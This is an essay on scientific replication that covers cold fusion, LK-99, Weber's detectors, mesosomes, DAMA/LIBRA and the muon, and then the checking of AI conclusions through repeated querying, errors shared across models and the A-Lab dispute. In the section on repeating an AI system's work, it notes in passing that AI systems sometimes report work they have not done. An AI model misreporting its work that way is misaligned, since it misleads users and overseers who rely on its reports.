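The SCORE project, funded by the US military research agency DARPA, measured how often published findings survive reruns, reanalyses and repeats. The papers it examined date from 2009 to 2018 and cover fields from economics to psychology. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part.

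A rerun ought to succeed every time. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and found that only 144 had data available. The team rebuilt some of the missing datasets from public sources and tested 143 papers in all. They reproduced the published numbers exactly for 53.6 per cent of these and at least roughly for 73.5 per cent. When the original researchers had shared both data and code, the team at least roughly reproduced the numbers for about 88 per cent of papers. When the team had to rebuild the dataset and write new code, they did so for only about 38 per cent. Some of those failures probably reflect incomplete descriptions of the method rather than wrong results.

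In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 studies, choosing their own methods. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave the same effect size as the original, within a narrow margin, but 74 per cent led to the same conclusion. 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. Whether a result holds up may also depend on who checks it. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), 72 per cent of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction, but more experienced teams found the results less robust.

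*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers using new data. The repeats found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1 per cent of the claims, or 49.3 per cent of the papers if each paper counts once. Small samples do not explain the failures, since the typical repeat had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The effects were also smaller in the repeats, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

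Effects should shrink somewhat when studies are repeated, because researchers and journals select for significant results. In a subsample of 200 papers, about 90 per cent of the reported outcomes were statistically significant. A study that reaches significance partly by luck overstates its effect, and that luck does not carry over to the repeat. The replication success rate also depends on the definition of success. It ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across the thirteen definitions the SCORE researchers applied.

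A finding can be true even if an attempt to repeat it fails, because no repeat is exact. Suppose a study in 2009 tested how Americans responded to Barack Obama as president. Someone repeating it today could test responses to Obama again or to the current president, and the right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama or about whoever is president. If the result changes, the two teams can reasonably disagree about whether the new study was a replication.

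### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They passed a current between platinum and palladium electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Deuterium soaked into the palladium, and the jar seemed to give off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Fusion normally needs temperatures like those inside stars, so the claim contradicted half a century of nuclear physics. It also raised hopes of a vast source of energy.

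The equipment was cheap, and other laboratories began trying to repeat the experiment within hours. The US Energy Department asked a panel to review the results, and the panel published its findings that November in the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989). Most laboratories had found no extra heat. In *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, Greco (2021) counts 13 of 18 experiments that found none.

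Most of the positive results came from open cells, where the current splits some of the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which escape as gas. Experimenters had to allow for the energy that the gas carried away. With a voltage V and a current I, they calculated the excess heat as

$$P_{\text{excess}} = P_{\text{heat}} - I\,(V - 1.527)$$

where 1.527 volts is the share of the voltage that goes into splitting the water. If some of the gas recombined inside the cell, it would give that energy back as ordinary chemical heat, and the formula would count it as excess. As Greco notes, the reported excesses were far smaller than full recombination would have produced, so partial recombination could account for them. Someone who repeated the experiment in another open cell could easily have repeated the mistake.

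Checking for the products of fusion damaged the claim more. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce helium or tritium, together with a neutron, a proton or a gamma ray. One watt of heat from fusion should come with about a trillion atoms of helium or tritium per second. Pons and Fleischmann's own neutron count was a billion times too low for the heat they reported, and no later experiment resolved the discrepancy. Researchers could use this test without mastering the Utah procedure, because it could count against even the cells that seemed to produce heat.

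The panel called the evidence for cold fusion unpersuasive and advised against a special research programme, though it was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments. It did not claim to have disproved every report. Even the strongest supporters said the effect came and went for unknown reasons, and the panel pointed out that they could therefore dismiss any failed repeat as an experiment that had not worked. They could blame the source of the palladium, the batch of heavy water, the size of the electrodes, the running time, the current or some unknown impurity.

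A second government review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion, although one reviewer was convinced. Google later funded a retest by about 30 researchers, according to the University of British Columbia's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) reported no evidence of the effect after several years of work. They had started out open to the possibility that scientists had rejected it too soon, so their failure to find it is harder to attribute to hostility.

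### LK-99

In July 2023 a team in Seoul announced that LK-99, a material made from lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but all those then known to work at ordinary pressure had to be cooled below −100°C. The team showed a sharp drop in resistance at about 105°C and a video of a fragment partly floating above a magnet. They had also published the recipe, so laboratories and amateurs around the world started trying to make it.

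In the first repeats, some samples half-floated, some had low resistance and many did neither. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which the Korean team said the resistance had fallen. The recipe also produces copper sulphide, whose crystal structure changes at about 104°C, with a large drop in resistance. Physicists in Beijing made one sample with a lot of copper sulphide and another with little. The impure sample's resistance plunged much as the Korean team had described, but the purer sample's did not. Other groups showed that ordinary magnetism could make a fragment half-float.

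By mid-August, researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals of LK-99 by a method that left out the sulphur. The crystals were insulators, with resistances in the millions of ohms.

Someone who followed the Korean recipe faithfully would have made the same impurity and might have seen the same drop. The Stuttgart crystals were informative because their makers used a different method that avoided the impurity. They could do this because the claim was about a compound, which people can make in more than one way. Supporters of cold fusion never specified conditions under which their effect would reliably appear, so if anyone changed the original experiment, supporters could say the essential ingredient was missing.

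### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, saw a general problem behind such replies. In the early 1970s he had interviewed physicists about the American physicist Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Weber hung aluminium cylinders, each weighing more than a tonne, in vacuum tanks and fitted them with sensors that could register vibrations smaller than an atomic nucleus. From 1969 he reported that cylinders in Maryland and near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres apart, often shook at the same moment. Most physicists believed that gravitational waves existed, but Weber's were so strong that the Milky Way would have had to convert an implausible amount of its mass into waves to produce them.

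Groups in several countries built detectors and found nothing. Weber replied that their equipment and methods of analysis differed from his, so they had not really repeated his experiment. Collins argued that the experiments alone could not settle who was right. To know whether gravitational waves of that strength reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector, meaning one that gives the right result. But they disagreed about whether the right result was a signal or no signal. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress, and concluded that scientists escape it only through judgements about people, reputations and plausibility that the data do not determine.

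The circle arises when the only sign that an apparatus works is the disputed effect. Usually it does not arise, because people know what success looks like. For example, someone who builds a laser to cut steel can see whether it cuts steel.

Allan Franklin went back to the published record and replied that physicists had rejected Weber's claims for good reasons. Critics had found a programming error that produced almost all the coincidences in several days of his data. Weber had also reported coincidences with a detector in Rochester, New York, but the two sets of records turned out to be four hours apart because of a time-zone mix-up. When physicists shook their detectors with small electrical pulses, the critics' method of analysis picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber accepted this but said that real waves might have a different shape. Several critics then also analysed their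 own data with his method and still found nothing.

Franklin is largely right about Weber. A programming error is an error, and events four hours apart are not simultaneous, whether or not gravitational waves exist. Checks like these break the circle because people can agree on them before they agree about the effect. The electrical pulses are weaker evidence that a detector works because, as Collins pointed out, real waves might not resemble them. Collins is also right that a failed repeat alone could not settle the matter. The physicists had to judge which differences between detectors mattered, and they had no rule for deciding when they had enough evidence.

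Later evidence supports the verdict against Weber. In 2015 LIGO, an observatory that has tested its staff with planted signals, detected gravitational waves thousands of times too weak for Weber's cylinders to register. Richard Garwin, one of Weber's fiercest critics, also sat on the 1989 cold fusion panel. In that case, the fusion products provided evidence that did not depend on whose experiment had worked, much as the programming error had in Weber's.

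### Repeating an AI system's work

People can apply all four kinds of replication to an AI system's conclusions. The simplest is to rerun the code an AI agent used to analyse some data and check whether it produces the number the agent reported. This is useful because AI systems sometimes report work they have not done. It requires a record of the code, the data, the settings and the exact version of the model. Companies update and withdraw their models, so a user who did not note the version may never be able to rerun the original query.

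In a fresh reanalysis, a person or system that has not seen the first conclusion analyses the same data. If both analysts are AI models, they may share faults, so their agreement can mislead. Repeating the analysis on new data guards better against chance patterns and memorised answers. For example, if an AI system reports finding a warning sign of heart failure in one hospital's records, researchers can look for it in another hospital's records that the system has never seen. They could also change the design by measuring the patients' hearts with ultrasound, in case the supposed sign reflects how the hospital codes its records.

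### Asking one model many times

Someone who asks one model the same question fifty times has done none of these things. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary, and users often take the most common one, which removes some random slips. But every answer comes from the same network with the same training, and the user has collected no new evidence about the world.

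Voting can even make matters worse. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the majority of an odd number k of answers is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{k-j}$$

as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) sets out. When p is 0.6, nine votes raise the chance of a right answer to 73 per cent and 101 votes to about 98 per cent. When p is 0.4, nine votes lower it to 27 per cent and 101 votes to about 2 per cent. The votes converge on whatever the model tends to answer. A user who does not already know whether p is above one half cannot tell from the agreement which case applies.

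Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's answer is right when the model gives it repeatedly. Fifty-three people on a graduate course put difficult questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, 50 times each, and collected 265,000 answers. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. At least four-fifths of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 per cent of the GPQA cases, but the shared answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases.

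Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate from these figures of how strongly agreement indicates a correct answer. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48 per cent of the time overall and 52 per cent of the time when agreement was high. High agreement therefore raised the odds of a correct answer from 0.92 to 1.08, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Knowing that most of the fifty answers agreed added very little evidence that the most common one was right. For the mid-sized version, when asked to reason step by step, the ratio was about 1.9.

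Ding's data have weaknesses. Nobody recorded the model versions, the students wrote their own prompts, and a few of the official answers may be wrong. Ding reran 48 of the questions with a recorded version and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the mid-sized model's did but were no more accurate. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now. In a small test of Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, answers with high agreement were wrong 36 per cent of the time.

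Models that reason before answering are more accurate, but their remaining errors agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random would be the same. With the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, this chance rose from 38 to 51 per cent when reasoning was on. It rose in all ten comparisons, across two sizes of model and five sets of questions. Reasoning also cut the number of questions that the models mostly got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of voting among repeated answers. But when the models were wrong, a user comparing those answers would have had less disagreement to warn them.

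Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why wrong answers agree. They simulated a model that answers independently each time but has a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question. For five models with downloadable weights, the simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement among wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 per cent on competition mathematics. Asking a model the same question more times can therefore measure its preference for an answer more precisely without showing that the answer is correct.

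Scattered answers are more useful, because they indicate that the model has no settled answer. Users can also learn more by changing something that should not affect the answer. When Ding shuffled the order of the options in 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in only 56 per cent of cases, and the mid-sized model's did so in 35 per cent. Repeating an identical query fifty times would not have revealed this fault, because the options would have stayed in the same order.

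### The A-Lab's new materials

Outsiders reanalysed data from one AI system, the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mixed and heated powders to make compounds that computer models had predicted, and software classified each attempt as a success or failure. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it had tried to make.

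The software assessed success using X-ray diffraction. X-rays passing through a powder produce a pattern of peaks that depends on the spacing of its atoms. The software calculated the pattern expected from the predicted compound, then adjusted the details to fit the measured pattern as closely as possible. A good fit does not rule out other compounds, because different structures can give nearly the same pattern.

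Chemists at Princeton University and University College London checked the results by hand and concluded that none of the materials was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). Some of the fits were very poor, and other samples looked more like mixtures of familiar compounds. The most common problem was that the computer models had predicted crystals in which each element has its own positions, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random, which is called disorder. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The list of predictions contained no disordered compounds, so nothing prompted the A-Lab to check for them.

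Running the A-Lab again would not have revealed any of this, because the robots would have made the same powders and the software would have compared them with the same incomplete list. Leeman and colleagues say the underlying mistake was looking only for evidence that the predicted compound was present, without testing whether known compounds could explain the pattern.

The developers explained in a January 2026 correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*) that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and independent reviewers had assessed the work. They stood by 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound because it had mistakenly been included in the training data. In the amended abstract of *An autonomous laboratory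 for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, they now claim 36 compounds from 57 targets.

In the correction, the A-Lab team concedes the point about novelty but not Leeman and colleagues' argument that the software misidentified most of the products. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) later gave the critics some support on disorder. It examined 35 of the reported successes and found that chemists had already reported disordered versions of 22 of them. That does not prove which version the A-Lab made. Both sides reanalysed the same diffraction patterns, which may not distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one when two elements scatter X-rays almost equally. Chemists would have to examine the powders with another technique to decide those cases.

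## Independent instruments and shared errors

A different kind of instrument may avoid a fault that a repeat with the same equipment would reproduce. *Microscopes*, a chapter of Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, explains why agreement between two unlike instruments is so persuasive. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets show small dots called dense bodies, which might have been artifacts of the microscope. Biologists laid slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then stained the slices with a fluorescent dye and looked again with a light microscope. Using the letters to identify each square, they found the dots in the same places under both microscopes.

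The electron microscope sends electrons through the sample, while the fluorescence microscope collects light that the dye gives off. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing the same false pattern. Each microscope might produce spurious dots, but the two would be very unlikely to put them in the same places. Hacking's teacher in the laboratory, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts and changed his mind within five minutes of examining the finished pictures.

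Hacking considers this an excellent reason to believe in the dots, though not a conclusive one. Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, points out that both microscopes examined blood that somebody had already collected, stored and prepared, and any of those steps could still have created the dots.

Two checks are independent if they do not share likely sources of error. Another device or team helps only if it removes such a source. ICARUS, for example, still shared OPERA's satellite link. Two checks can be independent for one kind of error but not another, as the microscopes were for faults in forming the image but not for faults in preparing the blood. Philosophers call a hypothesis robust when it has support from several techniques "with independent background assumptions". *Robustness and dark matter observation* quotes this definition from Jacob Stegenga.

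### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose a false claim has a 1 per cent chance of passing each of two checks. If the checks are independent, it will pass both only once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that half of each check's 1 per cent comes from a cause that affects both, such as a contaminated sample. If s is the chance that the shared cause fools both checks, and r is the chance that a check is fooled for reasons of its own, then

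$$P(\text{both fooled}) = s + (1 - s)\,r^2 \approx 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.005$$

which is about once in 200 times. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same formula for groups of AI models.

By Bayes' rule, if a true claim always passes, then passing one check multiplies the odds on the claim by 100, and passing two independent checks multiplies them by 10,000. With the shared cause, passing both multiplies them by only 200, so the second check only doubles the odds. A third or a tenth check with the same weakness adds almost nothing, because when the shared cause makes a false claim pass two checks, it makes the claim pass the others too. A much cruder check can add more if it is independent. If a false claim would pass it one time in ten, then passing both it and one of the original checks multiplies the odds by 1,000.

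The calculation assumes we know how much the checks have in common. In practice people have to guess, and in one case microbiologists guessed wrong for about 15 years.

### Mesosomes

To see inside bacteria with an electron microscope, biologists preserved the cells with chemicals, usually including osmium tetroxide, and cut them into very thin slices. Many of the slices contained a folded membrane near the middle of the cell, which Philip Fitz-James named the mesosome in 1960. Woutera van Iterson thought mesosomes might be the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply larger cells with energy. Antoinette Ryter's pictures led to a model in which mesosomes attached the cell's DNA to its outer membrane and split in two to separate the copies of the DNA.

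Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls how the doubts began. Around 1967, Nanninga began examining bacteria by freeze-fracture, which needs no chemical preservative. The microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the resulting replica. An early paper from this work, *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching*, still described the mesosome's surface. But Nanninga eventually concluded that mesosomes did not appear in cells frozen directly, though they did appear in cells first treated with osmium tetroxide.

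Nanninga froze, cracked and coated both sets of cells in the same way and changed only the preservative, so the preservative was the obvious explanation for the difference. This made it a better test than adding a second technique. Conference audiences responded with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. In a 1971 paper, Nanninga wrote only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions from chemically preserved cells, which was milder than Nanninga's real opinion. Microbiologists stopped regarding the mesosome as a real structure in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003).

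The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that this episode counts against robustness. Microscopists had prepared bacteria with various techniques and kept finding mesosomes, so by that standard mesosomes should have been real. Rasmussen concluded that microscopists did not use robustness to decide reliably between conflicting observations. He compared the affair to the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves, with experimenters judging a method by whether it gave the result they expected.

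Culp (1994) replied in *Defending Robustness* that Rasmussen had read too little of the research. Most of the techniques that showed mesosomes were variations on chemical preservation, so they depended on many of the same assumptions. Freeze-fracture did not depend on those assumptions, and biochemists had also failed to find any special function or composition that distinguished mesosomes. *Defending Robustness* argues that the data against mesosomes were more robust and that microscopists were right to rely on them.

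Robert Hudson rejected both accounts in *Mesosomes* (1999). He argues that microbiologists asked which procedure was more reliable and decided that it was freezing, rather than counting how many independent methods supported each side. They had some evidence for this, since yeast cells frozen for the same technique could resume growing after thawing. Nederbragt objects that nobody would have reassessed the chemicals unless another method had first given a conflicting result.

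Culp's reply answers most of Rasmussen's argument. If the preservative created mesosomes, every technique that used it would show them, so agreement among those techniques was weak evidence from the start. But microscopists at the time could see that their methods differed in many ways, and only later learned that the one thing most of them had in common, the preservative, was causing the error. Hudson is also right that independence can't settle which of two conflicting methods to believe, and that somebody has to work out what each method does to the cell.

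Researchers have since used mesosomes as a possible sign of damage to the cell membrane. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that bacteria treated with diaphorin, a compound that slows their growth, contained many structures resembling mesosomes, which were not conspicuous in untreated cells.

### DAMA/LIBRA's yearly cycle

Physicists think galaxies contain large amounts of unseen matter, called dark matter, because visible matter has too little gravity to explain how galaxies move. If dark matter consists of particles drifting through our galaxy, the Earth should meet more of them around June, when its motion around the sun adds to the sun's own motion, than around December. DAMA/LIBRA, an experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory, looked for this cycle in 250 kilograms of sodium iodide crystals, which flash when a particle hits them. *Dark matter direct detection*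 (2025) reports a yearly cycle that persisted through 20 years of data, with an amplitude of about 0.02 events per day per kilogram of crystal per kiloelectronvolt of energy.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for a cycle that has lasted so long, but many other things vary with the seasons, and some of them might affect a detector. Experiments with other materials, such as liquid xenon, found no sign of dark matter. They did not rule it out as the cause of the cycle, because the particles might interact differently with sodium or iodine than with xenon. Physicists therefore built two more detectors from the same kind of crystal.

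*Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data* (2025) describes both experiments. COSINE-100, in South Korea, began taking data in October 2016 and used 61 kilograms of crystal in its analysis. ANAIS-112, in Spain, has run with 112.5 kilograms since August 2017. COSINE-100's early results were consistent both with DAMA/LIBRA's cycle and with no cycle, so they could not settle the question. An independent check is of little use until it is sensitive enough to distinguish between the two possibilities.

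The two teams then pooled three years of data from each experiment. *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found no cycle and disagreed with DAMA/LIBRA by 3.7 sigma in one energy range and 2.6 in another. With six years from each, the disagreement grew to 4.68 and 3.53 sigma. The amplitude in the wider range was 0.0005, with an error of 0.0019. *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (2026) reports that each experiment also excludes the cycle on its own, COSINE-100 at three sigma and ANAIS-112 at four.

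The new detectors shared a lot with DAMA/LIBRA, including the crystal material and much of the analysis method. If they had found the cycle too, a critic could have attributed it to a seasonal effect on sodium iodide detectors. But shared features can't explain why DAMA/LIBRA shows a cycle and the others don't. Researchers who want to confirm a result should therefore choose a check that shares few sources of error with the original. If they expect to refute it, a close copy may work better, because it leaves the original team fewer differences to appeal to.

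One such difference remains. When a particle strikes an atomic nucleus in the crystal, only part of the energy becomes light. DAMA/LIBRA reported a larger share for its crystals than other groups have measured in theirs. If so, the same collision would register at different energies in different detectors. According to *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (2024), the ANAIS-112 team allowed for this in an earlier analysis and still found no cycle, but its result then disagreed with DAMA/LIBRA's by only 2.3 sigma. The COSINE-100 team considered the question unresolved.

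Physicists have designed other tests that have less in common with DAMA/LIBRA. *Enhancing European Cooperation in the Search for Dark Matter* (2025) describes COSINUS, which uses very cold sodium iodide and a different way of detecting particles, and SABRE, which will use a detector in the southern hemisphere for comparison. The seasons are reversed there, but a cycle caused by dark matter would still peak in June. None of these experiments can show what produced DAMA/LIBRA's cycle. Until someone identifies the cause, the case against dark matter as the explanation rests on other experiments' failure to detect the cycle.

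### The muon's magnetism

In another long-running anomaly, the measurement survived and the prediction changed. The muon is a short-lived, heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. Its strength is given by a number, g, that would be exactly 2 if the muon did not interact with the particles that briefly appear and vanish around it. Physicists study the small excess,

$$a_\mu = \frac{g - 2}{2}$$

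which is about 0.00117. All kinds of particle contribute to it, including any that nobody has discovered yet, so a gap between the measured and predicted values could be a sign of new physics.

An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found a higher value for the muon's anomalous magnetic moment than theory predicted. Fermilab repeated the measurement with the same 15-metre magnet but a new muon beam and new detectors. Because they used the same magnet, the two experiments could have shared some errors, although the Fermilab team adjusted and mapped the magnetic field afresh. Fermilab's first result, in 2021, confirmed Brookhaven's with similar precision (Zaid, 2025, *Run 2/3 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment*). The combined result of the two experiments differed from the prediction by 4.2 sigma. Fermilab's uncertainty then fell from 460 parts per billion to 200 in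 2023 and to 127 in the final result (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*).

The prediction comes from the Standard Model, the established theory of particles. Its most uncertain part is the effect of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. For the 2020 consensus, physicists calculated this effect from measurements of collisions between electrons and positrons. Several groups did so, but they used largely the same data, so their agreement could not reveal a fault in it.

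Other physicists calculated the effect directly from the theory of quarks, using supercomputers to simulate a small region of space and time divided into a grid. This method doesn't need the collision data, and its prediction was higher and closer to the measured value. Several groups got similar answers. A newer collision experiment in Russia also disagreed with the older ones. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), a new consensus from an international group of theorists, relied on the grid calculations and agreed with experiment.

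More measurements of the muon, however precise, could not have revealed this, because the problem was in the prediction. Physicists still had to explain why the collision experiments disagreed, and the new prediction was less precise than the measurement. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, say that the prediction would have to become four times as precise to make full use of the experiment, so a smaller gap could still emerge.

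### How often language models make the same mistake

People often check one language model's answer by asking another company's model. The two models may differ in design, but they have usually learned from much of the same text, and their developers use similar training methods. Researchers can measure how much this matters by giving many models questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes.

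Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent at random. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any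 connection.

Some of this overlap probably doesn't come from shared training. Question writers try to make wrong options tempting, so models that work quite differently could still choose the same one. Some answers in the key may also be wrong. If two models both answer such a question correctly, they will be counted as making the same mistake. This will affect accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes. Even so, anyone who relies on agreement between models needs to know how often they choose the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

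The overlap can be larger on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

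In June 2026 Chen tested how often an entire group of models fails together, using 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical estimate based on how often pairs of models fail together was 2.3 per cent, so comparing models two at a time can badly understate how often a large panel fails. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed on ten of the questions. With enough models, at least one will usually guess the right option, which can hide that none of them could have worked it out.

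Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted shared error into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

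$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people found ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not share. But two other sets of sentences gave similar results of 2.3 and 2.5 votes.

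Models also share errors in forecasting, where answers are harder to learn from a textbook. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the models' correlation.

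Choosing a model from another developer may help less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 models with downloadable weights. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

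Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. If an equally accurate model from another family replaces one of them and the correlation falls to 0.26, the figure falls to 8.2 per cent. But if the replacement accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the figure is 9.5 per cent. Something similar happened in the experiment, where the team read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activity, the share rose slightly.

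Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models, in separate questions, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent. A model that has learned never to contradict itself will therefore pass this test while still making mistakes.

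### Which checks are most independent of an AI system

These results suggest a rough order for the checks available to somebody with a surprising AI conclusion. The table starts with the least independent.

| Check | Sources of error it probably shares with the original conclusion |
|---|---|
| The same model again | Its training, its design and any settled preference for a wrong answer |
| Another language model | Much of the training text, similar training methods and the wording of the question |
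| A model trained on other data | Any facts or assumptions that went into both sets of data |
| A formal proof checker | The translation of the claim into formal language |
| A physical experiment | Anything the AI system chose, carried out or interpreted |

Chen's measurements support the order of the first two. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from one model and 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. By Kohli's formula, nine answers from the one model would count as about 1.2 independent votes, and nine from different models as about 2.1. Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again, but even answers from different models provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

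A model trained on other data should be a better check, although separate data can be hard to find. If a language model predicts that early snowmelt will flood a valley, a hydrologist could compare the prediction with that of a model trained only on river gauge data. The second model wasn't trained on the articles that may have skewed the language model's prediction. But if those articles relied on a faulty gauge that also supplied the second model's data, both models could be wrong for the same reason.

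The table ranks the last two checks by how they work, since none of these studies measured them. A proof checker applies fixed rules and is not trained on the text used to train the AI system, so it is very unlikely to accept a bad argument merely because it sounds familiar. It can still approve a correct proof of the wrong statement. Experiment comes last in the table because, for claims about the physical world, it can also test the assumptions a proof would start from. It loses much of this advantage if the AI system also interprets the results, as the A-Lab's software did.

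A rough independent test may be more informative than a large panel of models. Suppose nine models unanimously support a claim and such verdicts are right 90.9 per cent of the time, as in Kohli's experiment. The odds that the claim is true are then about 10 to 1. If the claim also passes a simple measurement that true claims always pass and false ones pass one time in ten, the odds rise to 100 to 1, far higher than adding more models could have raised them.

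## Calibration, planted signals and blind tests

A measurement that lets through only one false claim in ten is valuable only if people know that rate. They can find it by calibration, which means trying the measurement on cases whose answers they already know. A laboratory with a new blood test for a virus, for example, tries it on people who certainly have the virus and people who certainly don't, and counts the mistakes in each group. Calibration shows how often an instrument misses real effects and how often it reports effects that aren't there.

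A calibrated instrument can still give misleading results in a particular experiment if something other than the supposed cause produces the effect. Experimenters can test for this by removing the supposed cause, which should make a real effect vanish. In a null test described in Symmetry, researchers point a telescope at a blank wall, so any remaining signal must come from the equipment. In a jack-knife test, researchers split the data into parts that should agree, such as Monday's and Tuesday's, and look for a signal that appears in only one.

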